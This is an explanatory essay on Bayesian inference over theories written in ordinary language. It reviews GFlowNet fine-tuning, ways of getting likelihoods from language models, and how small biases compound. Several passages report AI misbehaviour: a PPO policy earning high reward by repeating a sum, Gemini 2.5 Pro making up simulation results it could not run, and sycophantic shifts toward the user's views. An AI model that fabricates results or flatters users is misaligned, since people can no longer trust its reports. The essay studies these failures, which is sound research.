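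The same formula shows that reinforcement learning can have the posterior as its target. If the original probability is the prior p(Z | X), the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood p(Y | XZ), and β is 1, then the product is the prior times the likelihood, which is proportional to the posterior. The choice of target therefore matters more than the name of the training method. Hu and colleagues describe GFlowNets as a kind of reinforcement learning that seeks diversity, and they note that for text their loss is equivalent to an existing reinforcement learning loss.

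But developers often choose much weaker penalties. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the likelihood to the tenth power, so the heat wave in the fish example would account for more than 99.9% of the samples instead of 57%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies weak penalties and equal rewards as common settings in which the target itself tends to be concentrated. Better training would then only bring the model closer to a narrow target.

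### What the language experiments measured

Hu and colleagues tested their method on four tasks in which Z is ordinary text or arithmetic. In some tasks, they raised the reward to the power 1 ÷ T, where T is the reward temperature, so the target was not the posterior itself. A value of T below 1 favors explanations that are already probable. The table gives the value of T at the end of training.

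| Task | What Z is | Length of Z in tokens | Policy's input | Final T | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | The next sentence | Up to a set maximum | X | Below 1 | Probability and variety of the sentences |
| Filling in a story | The fourth of five sentences | 5 to 25 | X and Y | 0.85 | Similarity to the original sentence; coherence |
| Classifying reviews | A reason for calling a review objective or subjective | 1 to 5 | X | 1.0 | Accuracy of the labels |
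| Arithmetic | Steps worked out with a calculator | 5 to 20 | X | 0.5 | Accuracy of the answers |

None of these results measures the distance between the policy and the true posterior. Setting T to 0.5, as in the arithmetic task, also changes the target. In the fish example, it would raise the heat wave's share from 57% to 78% and reduce the leak's from 24% to about 14%. The forecast of further deaths would fall from 0.42 to 0.32, even if the sampler matched that target perfectly.

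The story task is closest to what a theory generator would do, because the policy is given the outcome and has to generate an explanation for it. One story begins with Randy, lonely after separating from his wife, and ends with a decision that makes him happy. He gets a puppy in the original, while the trained policy's versions include getting a dog, visiting a friend, and phoning his former wife. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the trained policy's stories at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.3 for the originals.

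These scores show that the policy took the endings into account, but not that it sampled in the right proportions. A policy that had Randy get a dog every time would look more similar to the original than one that sampled each plausible explanation in proportion to its probability. Before the experiment, Hu and colleagues had to fine-tune the scoring model on a large collection of such stories, because none of the pretrained models they tried gave plausible stories a high probability.

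In the other two tasks, GFlowNet fine-tuning was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning with ten labeled reviews (71.4% versus 64.3%) and on arithmetic with three numbers (95.2% versus 72.1%). With 50 labeled reviews, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead.

The review task would have been the easiest place to check whether the policy's sampling frequencies match the posterior probabilities, because it has the shortest explanations and keeps T at 1. Hu and colleagues list the reasons the policy gave most often. For objective reviews, the top three were that the review is "about a factual event" (11.45%), "describing a factual event" (10.23%) and "based on a factual statement" (9.47%). These are nearly the same reason in different words, so there are fewer distinct explanations than distinct texts. The list doesn't include posterior probabilities to compare with these frequencies.

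A partial comparison with the posterior was possible without computing the intractable sum. For two reasons given for the same review, the ratio of the policy's probabilities should equal the ratio of the rewards. Checking many pairs would show whether the policy divides its probability correctly among the reasons it writes, but would miss any reasons it never writes.

### High accuracy from a sampler that may have missed its target

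The arithmetic results suggest that a policy can do well on a task without matching its target distribution. Hu and colleagues placed three worked examples before each problem when calculating the reward, to discourage wrong reasoning, but the scoring model still gave high rewards to useless text. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO policy merely repeated the sum and received a log reward of −2.39. The GFlowNet policy wrote out the correct steps and received a lower log reward, −11.72.

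A difference of 9.33 in the logarithm is a factor of about 11,000. If these are the rewards used in training, a policy that matched its target would be about 11,000 times as likely to repeat the sum as to write those correct steps. Sharpening the target would increase that ratio. The GFlowNet policy nevertheless solved 75.4% of problems of this length, which require adding or subtracting four numbers.

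The 50 worked solutions in the buffer are the more likely reason for the policy's success. They gave the policy examples of correct reasoning, and accuracy collapsed without them. Hu and colleagues instead credit the policy's matching of the whole distribution, which they say keeps it from settling on a single kind of high-reward text, but that is hard to reconcile with such a lopsided reward. The policy may have learned from the solutions, with training ending well before it reached the repetitive text that the scoring model rates so highly. More training toward the stated target could then have made its answers worse.

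In the arithmetic tests, Hu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model almost always picks its most probable next token. The tested texts were therefore not samples from the distribution that the policy had learned. A low temperature is sensible for getting correct answers to sums, but it discards the less probable explanations that a theory generator is supposed to keep.

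The comparison with PPO is also less direct than it looks, because the two methods were trained toward different distributions. The PPO runs used a penalty whose strength started at 0.2 and adapted during training. The experiment shows that the whole GFlowNet method, including its buffer of worked solutions, did better on these problems than this version of PPO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of proportional sampling.

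### From single texts to sets of statements

A theory in the 2025 Scientist AI design is a set of statements with causal links, whereas Z in these experiments is a single short text. Hu and colleagues write that their approach also applies to trees and to sets of statements in ordinary language, given a likelihood model p(Y | XZ), but they did not test this.

Training a policy to sample sets of statements would require restoring a term that Hu and colleagues left out of the original subtrajectory-balance loss. A policy can write a given string in only one way, from left to right, but it can write a set of three statements in six orders. If each order counted as a separate text with the full reward, the set would appear six times as often as a single statement with the same reward. The missing term corrects for this by dividing the credit among the orders. Hu and colleagues could omit it because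 it always equals 1 for strings.

The likelihood model is harder to supply. In the cat story, Y is a sentence, so a language model can compute its probability given the text before it. In the lake example, Y would include water temperatures and a count of dead fish, and the statement "A tank at the factory leaked" doesn't specify how many fish should die or at which end of the lake.

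## How can a theory written in ordinary language assign a probability to data?

The reward in GFlowNet training includes a likelihood, so something has to supply the probability of the data if the theory is true. An equation with a noise term supplies it directly. Suppose a theory states that

days to recovery = 10 − 2 × dose + noise

where the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one day. At a dose of 2, the curve centers on 6 days. A patient who recovers after 7 days then has a probability density of 0.242, and one who recovers after 9 days has 0.004. Without the noise term, any result other than exactly 6 days would have a probability of zero, and one slow patient would refute the theory.

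A sentence has no noise term. Take the theory "The drug helps most patients" and a trial in which 7 of 10 patients recover. If each patient recovers independently with probability p, the probability of exactly seven recoveries is

120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³

where 120 is the number of ways to choose the seven patients. "Most" could mean a p of 60%, 75% or 90%. The table compares each reading with a rival theory, that the drug does nothing and half of all patients recover anyway, which has a likelihood of 0.117.

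| Reading of "most" | Likelihood | Ratio to the rival's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.215 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 0.250 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.057 | 0.5 |

On the first two readings the trial supports the drug, and on the last it counts against it by two to one.

One can average over the readings instead of choosing among them. Weighting the three equally gives 0.174, and spreading belief evenly over every rate between 50% and 100% gives 0.161. Both averages slightly favor the drug, but someone still has to choose the weights. The calculation also treats "helps" as "recovers", although "helps" implies a comparison with what would have happened without the drug. Nor does the sentence specify whether patients recover independently. The calculation assumes they do, which would be wrong if they were reinfecting one another.

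There are at least five ways to fill such gaps.

| Where the likelihood comes from | What it needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The token probabilities of the data, written out after the theory | A language model with accessible token probabilities | Data that are themselves text |
| A program or statistical model that expresses the theory | A faithful translation and an assumption about noise or sampling | Rules, counts and measurements |
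| A language model's predictions from the theory, scored against the outcomes | Cases with known outcomes and a chosen error rate | Classification, rule discovery and, with a different score, numerical prediction |
| A language model's answer when someone asks for the probability | A model that judges probabilities well | Almost anything one can describe |
| A network trained to give probabilities of statements | Contextualized training data | In principle, any true-or-false statement |

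### The probability of the words

Hu and colleagues took the likelihood from token probabilities. If the text of the data consists of the tokens d₁ to dₙ and T is the theory, then

p(data | T) = p(d₁ | T) × p(d₂ | T, d₁) × … × p(dₙ | T, d₁ … dₙ₋₁)

For the drug trial, one would place "7 of the 10 patients recovered" after the theory and compute the probability of that sentence. "Seven out of ten got better" reports the same trial but would have a different probability. This does no harm if the choice of wording changes every theory's likelihood by the same factor, because the posterior depends only on the ratios between likelihoods. But the factor can depend on the theory. "Most patients recover" shares vocabulary with the first report, so it may make that report more probable than "Most people get well" does, even though the two theories mean the same thing.

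A fixed format removes much of this problem. One could have the model complete the line "Number of patients out of 10 who recovered:" and compare only the eleven possible answers. If the model gave "7" a probability of 0.12 and all eleven answers together 0.60, for example, the likelihood would be 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 0.20. This works for a count, but a long laboratory report has far too many alternatives to list.

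Token probabilities are a more natural choice when the data are something a person said, because the wording is part of the evidence. *Language and Experience* (2025) models a learner who has both direct experience of an environment and advice from others. The theories are programs that describe how the environment works. To weigh a piece of advice, the method uses the language model LLaMA 3.1 70B to estimate the probability that a speaker who believed a given theory would produce that message. These estimates are meant only to capture how advice shifts belief from one theory to another, not to recover exact probabilities for what speakers say.

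### Translating a theory into code

A program can determine exactly which observations fit a theory. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used this to model how people learn concepts. In one task, the Number Game, people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers from 1 to 100 are to belong to it. Ellis had a language model called Codex propose concepts in English, such as "powers of two", and translate each into a Python function. Running the function on all hundred numbers gives the concept's members. The likelihood of an example X under a concept C is then

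p(X | C) = (1 − ε) ÷ (number of members of C) + ε ÷ 100

if X belongs to C, and only ε ÷ 100 if it does not. The constant ε is the chance that an example comes at random from all hundred numbers, so one odd example lowers a concept's probability without eliminating it. Chan and Cotterell make no such allowance, and a single mismatch rules out a program.

The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "powers of two", which has seven members if one counts 1, and "even numbers", which has fifty. Ignoring ε, the likelihoods are (1/7)⁴ and (1/50)⁴, so the examples favor powers of two by a factor of about 2,600. After the 16 alone, the factor was only about 7. The narrower concept gains so much because Ellis assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept, which the English phrase "powers of two" doesn't imply.

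Ellis weighted each distinct proposal by its prior times its likelihood and averaged the predictions. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior tuned on human judgments, the averages closely matched ratings by eight people that Ellis had not used in the tuning. The match was much worse when Codex wrote the concepts directly in Python or proposed them without seeing the examples. DreamCoder, an earlier system that learns programs, matched the ratings less well despite considering about 10,000 hypotheses.

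A second task used 112 logical concepts about the size, color and shape of objects, with data from 1,596 people. Participants saw batches of one to five objects, picked those they thought belonged to the concept, and then learned the correct answers. Ellis modeled responses to the first 15 of the 25 batches, using GPT-4 to generate 100 rules after each. The likelihood allowed for random mistakes and gave older examples less weight, to imitate forgetting. The model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. It did somewhat better than a conventional program learner that had made about a billion search steps.

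Ellis also tested two new concepts on 16 people. The model correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority color" after two batches. For "shapes with the least common color" it predicted four batches, and people needed three. The conventional learner could express neither concept with its 28 built-in operations, which is a good argument for proposing theories in ordinary language.

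These results show that translated theories can support useful Bayesian inference, but they are a weaker test of the likelihoods. Success was measured by agreement with people, and Ellis had fitted about 400 parameters to human responses, nearly all of them in the prior. The concepts also had fairly definite translations. In the Number Game, replacing Codex with LLaMA 2 70B as the translator did not change the fit.

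"Most patients" is less definite, but Ellis's method would produce only one program for it. If that program checked whether more than half of the group recovered, 386 of the possible outcomes for ten patients would pass. Exactly seven patients recover in 120 of these, so if every passing outcome is equally probable, as before, the likelihood of seven recoveries is 0.31. No fixed recovery rate gives a likelihood that high. Ellis acknowledges that translating into Python postpones the problem of ambiguity.

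### Sentences inside a statistical model

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, leave the sentences in English and put them inside a statistical model of a collection of texts. Each sentence is a predicate φ, such as "is sports-related". A language model checks it against every text x and returns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The probability of a text is

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

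where the weights w are ordinary numbers. In one of their examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3. A sports text in another language then scores exp(3), or about 20, while an English text on another topic scores exp(−5), or about 0.007. Dividing each score by the sum over all texts in the collection turns it into a probability. That sum is easy to compute because the collection is finite, but the model gives no probability at all to a text from outside it.

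Finding good predicates is the hard part, because one cannot improve a sentence by small numerical adjustments. Zhong and colleagues first replace each predicate with a vector and adjust it to fit the data. They then sort a sample of texts by how well they match the vector, ask GPT-3.5 what distinguishes texts near the end of the list, and keep the five suggestions that best match the ordering. In each of ten further rounds, they look for the least useful predicate and try to replace it with a better one.

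Tests of the method used three kinds of problem with known answers: sorting texts from five collections into topics, explaining how the mix of articles changes over time, and finding what distinguishes 20 classes of articles that differ in topic, location and language. The table gives average F1 scores, which are 1 when a learned predicate picks out the same texts as the correct one and lower when it misses texts or includes wrong ones.

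| Method | Topics | Change over time | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without the later rounds | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Without the vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Fitting a statistical model therefore found much better explanations than prompting alone. A method designed only for topics scored 0.62 on the first problem. Performance ranged from 0.86 on one collection of news articles to 0.45 on a collection of bills. Zhong and colleagues also report that checking every predicate against every text is slow and the predicates are sometimes redundant.

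Data can't always settle which of two predicates is correct, as one of the matches shows. The correct predicate "has a topic of athlete" and the learned predicate "has a topic of sports" had an F1 score of 0.98. They mean different things, but they are true of almost the same texts in that collection, so their likelihoods would be nearly equal.

The predicates do not determine the weights, so Zhong and colleagues fit them to the data. In the drug trial, this would mean choosing the recovery rate that fits best, 70%, which gives a likelihood of 0.267. That is higher than the likelihood under any of the three readings fixed in advance, and much higher than the 0.161 from averaging over all rates above one half. Fitting is reasonable for Zhong and colleagues, who want the best description of a dataset and don't compute a posterior. But using the fitted likelihood in Bayes' rule would give a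 vague theory credit for whichever reading turned out to fit best.

### Averaging over many translations

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, makes the choice of translation part of the calculation. A language model reads a description t of a problem and writes many different statistical models m in Stan, a programming language for statistics. The probability of the data x given the description is then

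p(x | t) = the sum over m of p(m | t) × p(x | m)

Here p(m | t) is how often the language model writes the model m, and p(x | m) is the probability m gives to the data, averaged over m's unknown parameters. If the language model translated "most" as 60%, 75% and 90% equally often, the formula would give the drug trial data a probability of 0.174. Domke uses this average to make predictions from one description, but the same calculation could compare rival theories.

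One of his tests resembles the drug trial. A coin lands heads in 14 of 20 flips, and the task is to estimate its bias. The coin is described as straight from the US mint, as looking like a standard penny, or as visibly bent. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 1,024 statistical models for each description, and between 83% and 97% of them ran. Although the flips were the same, the estimates of the bias differed between the descriptions as one would expect.

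The averages often depend on very few models. In another test, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and the task was to predict whether it would rain the next day. Averaging all the models equally gave a probability of 0.57. Weighting them by their likelihoods gave 0.79, because one model that took several previous days into account dominated the result. For a harder problem about the density of gold along a rod, the language model wrote 16,384 models, but only 71 ran on the larger dataset, and one of those received almost all the weight. The language model could easily have failed to write a better one. Discarding programs that fail to run also removes interpretations that are hard to code but may be just as plausible.

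*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extends Ellis's approach. Each hypothesis has an English description, which determines its prior, and a Python program, which determines its likelihood. As new examples arrive, a language model revises the hypotheses and the method reweights them. In one test, people learned 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals at a time, the method predicted which procedures people would find hard far better than a specialized system that searched up to 500,000 programs. As in Ellis's work, the comparison is with people's performance, so it doesn't test whether the likelihoods are accurate.

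### Counting hits and misses

A theory can also make predictions without any translation into code. In *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), a text in ordinary language plays the role that numerical parameters play in other machine learning models, and a language model follows the text to predict outcomes. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, turn such predictions into a likelihood. If the predictions are right in H cases and wrong in M, then

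p(data | T) = (1 − ε)^H × ε^M

Here ε is 0.05, so each wrong prediction leaves the likelihood 19 times smaller than a right one would. If ε were zero, a single wrong prediction would rule out a theory. The formula uses only the predictions, so it works with commercial models that do not provide token probabilities.

Given the theory "The drug helps most patients", a language model would presumably predict recovery for each of the ten patients. Seven predictions are right and three are wrong, so the likelihood is 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.000087. This is the probability that exactly these seven patients recover. Multiplying by 120, the number of ways to choose seven patients from ten, gives about 0.010, the same as for a recovery rate of 95%. The scoring rule in effect treats "most" as 95%. It would treat "The drug helps all patients" and "The drug helps slightly more than half of patients"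 the same way, because both also lead to a prediction of recovery for every patient. The theory that half of all patients recover anyway gives no obvious prediction for any one patient.

The rule works much better for theories that predict which patients recover. If "The drug helps patients under 60" predicts all ten outcomes correctly, its likelihood is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is 6,859 times the likelihood of the "most" theory. Zhang and colleagues test their method on tasks of this kind, including one where the correct label depends on whether the sum of a number's digits is even.

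For numerical predictions they use the squared errors:

log p(data | T) = −(sum of squared errors) ÷ 2τ

Setting τ to 1, as they do, amounts to adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the result depends on the units. An error of one day lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5, but the same error recorded as 24 hours lowers it by 288. Rescaling the data or estimating τ would help. Either way, the amount of noise comes from the experimenter, not the theory.

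### Asking for the number

For some evidence, no program is practical. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. Each hypothesis is a product, such as a brand of shampoo, and each piece of data is a question with the customer's answer. Whether an answer fits a product is not generally something one can express in Python, so the assistant queries a language model:

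p(data | T) ≈ the model's estimate of how probable the data would be if T were true

The assistant updated its probabilities over a fixed list of products and chose the questions it expected to be most informative. It found the customer's preferred product more often than assistants that used prompting alone. But the experiment tested the whole system, and a shopping assistant can ask useful questions even when its likelihoods are rather inaccurate.

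A direct estimate can take the vagueness of "most" into account, unlike a count of hits and misses. Suppose a model treats every recovery rate from 50% to 100% as equally plausible. Its estimate for the whole trial should then be 0.161. If it instead estimates each patient's chance of recovery without the results for the others, it should give 0.75 each time. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten results together, with the factor of 120, gives 0.250. This is too high because each result is evidence about the recovery rate and should change the estimate for the next patient. Including the earlier results in each question avoids the error.

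The estimates for different outcomes must also add up to one. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of six, seven, eight and nine recoveries, those four estimates already total 1.2, which inflates the theory's likelihood compared with a rival whose estimates add up correctly. For this trial, one could ask about all eleven outcomes and divide each estimate by the total, but this doesn't work for a free-form observation because nobody can list all the alternatives. Whether real models answer such questions accurately is an empirical question.

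### A network trained on statements

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, a likelihood is simply another question for the Predictor:

p(data | T) ≈ Q("7 of the 10 patients recovered" | "The drug helps most patients", background)

Q is the probability that the Predictor assigns to the first statement, given that the others are true. A language model can be asked a question of the same form, but the Predictor's training is meant to make its answers to different questions consistent. Bengio and colleagues define its target as a single probability distribution over all combinations of true and false statements. For each theory, the target probabilities of the eleven outcomes therefore add to one.

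The Explainer could deal with vague words by proposing more precise statements z, such as "The recovery rate is about 75%". The likelihood would then be

the sum over z of Q(z | T) × Q(data | T, z)

which again gives 0.174 for three equally probable readings. This is Domke's average with readings in English instead of code. The weights could reflect how people actually use the word, if the training data included enough reports that say "most" alongside the measured numbers.

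The design requires every statement to be true or false, but "The drug helps most patients" is hard to classify if the recovery rate is 51%. Bengio and colleagues say that the meaning of a statement must come from the broader pattern of evidence, not from its wording alone. Rewriting the theory as "At least 60% of patients who take the drug recover within two weeks" would leave much less to interpretation.

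Separating facts from claims also changes what the likelihood measures. If the data are a company's statement that seven patients recovered, the Predictor has to estimate how likely the company would be to make that statement under each theory, allowing for the chance that it is false. This approach is the most general of the five, but so far it has only been specified, not tested.

### Theories that are expensive to compute with

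In the 2025 Scientist AI design, the world model has to rely on the inference machine's likelihood estimates for large problems, but the inference machine learns largely from examples that the world model generates. Errors in either component can therefore affect the other.

Suppose a theory states that the drug blocks an enzyme a parasite needs. Predicting how many of ten patients will recover requires knowing how much of the drug reaches the parasite, how quickly the parasite dies, and how the patients' immune systems respond. Imagine that the full calculation gives a recovery rate of 70% and so a likelihood of 0.267. An inference machine that could not do the calculation might spread its probability evenly over the eleven outcomes, giving each 0.091. That is lower than the 0.117 for a useless drug, so a correct theory would score lower than a wrong one because its consequences were too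 hard to work out. More data could make this worse. If ten separate trials had the same result and the machine made the same error each time, the theory's likelihood would be too low by a factor of about 47,000.

The 2025 proposal gives a reason to expect errors in this direction. Theories that require a lot of computation are often very detailed and give high probability to only a few combinations of observations. A machine with limited computing power is unlikely to find those combinations, so it underestimates the probability of the data.

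This is why the system would come to rely on chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. For large biological systems, even chemistry takes too much computation, so the system would use concepts from biology, which predict more abstract properties and leave out the full quantum state. Under the proposal, the choice of theory should therefore depend on the context.

This is a sensible way to decide which theory to use for a prediction, and scientists do much the same. It is less convincing as a way to assign posterior probabilities. A factory leak and a heat wave can be rival explanations of why the fish died, but quantum physics and chemistry can both be right about the same molecule. A low posterior for quantum physics would mean only that the system could not use the theory, so anyone who read it as the probability that the theory is true would be misled.

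The circularity might make the effect persist. If the inference machine underestimates a theory's likelihood at first, the world model rarely samples that theory, so the machine trains on few examples of its consequences and may keep underestimating the likelihood. GFlowNet training allows developers to add neglected theories from other sources, and the 2025 proposal suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate. That would ensure that the system considers known theories, but it wouldn't make their likelihoods easier to compute.

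Simpler methods can have the same bias. Domke's estimate of log p(x | m) is too low on average, and can be far too low for models whose posteriors are hard to approximate. Scoring by hits and misses counts the language model's own mistakes against the theory. If the language model applies the correct rule about sums of digits but mislabels 4 of 40 cases because it adds wrongly, the rule's likelihood falls by a factor of 19⁴, or about 130,000.

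The 2026 design instead targets the exact posterior, however much computation that would take. If a theory scores too low because its consequences are hard to derive, the low score counts as an error by the Predictor.

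## How far can a language model's likelihoods be trusted?

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so an error does harm when it raises one theory's likelihood relative to another's for reasons unrelated to how well the theories predict the data. Language models make several such errors. Most are small for a single observation, but multiplying likelihoods across many observations also multiplies their errors.

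### Style, topic and silent assumptions

A theory can score much higher on token probabilities just because its wording resembles the data. "Thermal stress caused hypoxia in the littoral zone" and "It got so hot that the fish near the shore ran out of oxygen" state nearly the same theory. If the data come from a biologist's field report, the model predicts more technical prose after the first version, so it gives each word of the report a slightly higher probability. An average gain of 5% per token over a report of 40 tokens would make the technical version's likelihood about 7 times as high, whereas the fish data themselves favored the heat wave over the leak by only a factor of 4.

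A theory's topic can mislead in the same way. The sentence "Tests found no solvent" is evidence against a chemical leak, but a theory about a leak makes the word "solvent" much more probable, and that could outweigh the effect of the word "no".

One way to look for such distortions is to compare a model's token likelihoods with its own changes of belief. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* for models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a model completes "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Adding the remark "I prefer reading social observers" changes the odds between the two. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should change by a factor equal to the remark's probability after a statement that Austen is the favorite, divided by its probability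 after the same statement about Shakespeare.

Over 6,460 such comparisons, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.74 in the best model, and larger models generally did better. But beliefs moved much less than the token likelihoods implied. If the remark's token probabilities favored Austen by 100 to 1, the odds would typically shift by a factor of only about 4 to 9, depending on the model. Imran and colleagues call this under-updating, but the beliefs may have moved about the right amount and the token likelihoods may have been too extreme. The gap was widest for remarks that were improbable as text, which fits the idea that much of the variation came from wording, though the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

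Other errors arise when a theory leaves out a detail that affects its likelihood. The leak theory had a likelihood of only 0.1 because most of the dead fish were at the warm, shallow end of the lake, but that value makes sense only if the factory is somewhere else. If the factory is at the shallow end, the likelihood might be 0.6, which would raise the leak's posterior from 0.24 to 0.65. Someone who considers both possibilities equally likely should average the two likelihoods, which gives a posterior of 0.52.

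If a language model returns a single number, we can't tell which of these cases the number represents. The model may also fill gaps in rival theories with different assumptions. Writing the assumptions into the theory makes them visible, but then each combination of assumptions must be scored as a separate theory, unless one averages over them as Domke does with statistical models.

### Wording and order

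If observations are independent given a theory, neither their order nor a paraphrase that preserves all the information should affect the theory's likelihood. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) tested a similar requirement with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each model classified descriptions of market conditions, and Dixon used its token probabilities to estimate the probability of each class. When he paraphrased the prompt, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and in all cases for GPT-4o-mini. When he moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the classes, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. The test used only 24 descriptions, but it suggests that checking a few paraphrases is not enough to show that a model's estimates are stable.

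Irrelevant information is another useful test. It has the same probability under every theory, so it should not change the posterior. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered language models' confidence and accuracy, and that conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses. Dixon's two models handled irrelevant information better, and an irrelevant administrative sentence changed their estimates only slightly on average.

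A language model can also neglect its prior when weighing evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for open-ended scientific discovery, reports a test in which a model with a strong prior on a hypothesis was given 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it. If the facts on each side are equally strong, they cancel out and the probability should not change. The model's stated probability dropped to 0.51, as if it had started near 0.5. Combining its prior and the evidence in a separate, explicit calculation gave 0.74. This is a single example, but it is a reason to get likelihoods from a model and multiply them by the prior outside it.

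### Probabilities that contradict one another

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "The tank leaked" and, in another conversation, 0.5 to "The tank did not leak". Someone who treated these as fair prices for bets that each pay $1 if correct would spend $1.10 on the pair and get back exactly $1, whether or not the tank leaked. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities violates the basic rules of probability.

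In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three language models. They tested whether equivalent statements received equal probabilities, whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one, and whether a broad event was at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. For example, a film can't be more likely to be rated at least 95% than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. When they asked related questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, had a violation in only one of 30 scenarios.

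Scoring each theory in a separate conversation keeps the text of one theory from influencing the score of another, but scores are also least consistent across separate conversations. A single conversation makes the scores more consistent, though they can still be wrong. It can also hold only so many theories, and their order may affect the scores.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested the relationship that matters most here, the one between a model's likelihoods and its posteriors. They asked six models for four probabilities: that an outcome X would occur, that some evidence E would appear if X were true, that E would appear if X were false, and that X would occur given E. The first three determine what the fourth should be. If a model gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, for instance, Bayes' rule requires

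(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

and a stated posterior of 0.9 would be too high by 0.23. The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. The method needs no correct answers, because it compares a model only with itself.

The root-mean-square error ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.269. Two numbers picked independently and at random between 0 and 1 have a root-mean-square difference of 0.41, so Mistral's posteriors had no useful connection with its priors and likelihoods. Rephrasing the question to ask how many times out of ten the model would call a statement true raised the error for five of the six models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's reached 0.498.

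Atwell and colleagues designed the study to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They compared prompts in which a third party believed X with prompts in which the user did. Attributing the belief to the user raised the odds of X by about 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% in Llama 3.2 3B. A scientist who mentions a favorite theory while asking for likelihoods could therefore bias the scores toward it.

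These errors don't show which of the four numbers is wrong. A model might misstate its likelihoods, or it might give sensible ones and then update badly. The models were also small, and newer ones can do much better on at least part of the task.

### What reasoning and training can fix

Filbry and colleagues built a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model must identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt contains the prior and the exact probability distributions, so the correct posterior can be calculated. By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability on average than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When the newer models could reason at length before answering, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The remaining mistakes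 were arithmetic errors.

A harder version used likelihoods that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run code and made up the results. Such errors are dangerous because they look like careful calculations. When Filbry and colleagues let the model run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

Training can also help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights a user prefers and must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The original model agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. Training on the users' true choices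 raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. Training on the true choices may have worked less well because they show what the user wanted but not what one could reasonably have concluded from the evidence so far.

These are good results, and they undercut the common claim that language models can't do Bayesian inference. But they mostly show how well a model updates once it has the likelihoods. ProteinWorld supplies the likelihoods in the prompt, and in the flight task a simple rule determines which flight a user with given preferences will choose. Filbry and colleagues also used a version of Twenty Questions in which the model had to supply its own likelihoods. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's posteriors stayed mostly consistent with those likelihoods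 for up to ten questions, but the test didn't check whether the likelihoods were right. A model could pass all three tests and still be badly wrong about how probable seven recoveries are if the hypothesis "The drug helps most patients" is true.

### How small errors compound

Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum, so the log-odds between two theories are the prior log-odds plus one log-likelihood ratio for each observation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An error of 0.05 nats changes a likelihood ratio by about 5%, which is too little to notice in a single case. But if the error always favors the same theory, 1,000 observations shift the log-odds by 50 nats, which multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

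The table compares this with random errors of the same typical size, which partly cancel.

| Observations | Factor from a constant bias of 0.05 nats | Typical factor from random errors of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 148 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4.9 |

A constant bias is therefore far more dangerous than noise, and averaging repeated answers from the model removes only the noise.

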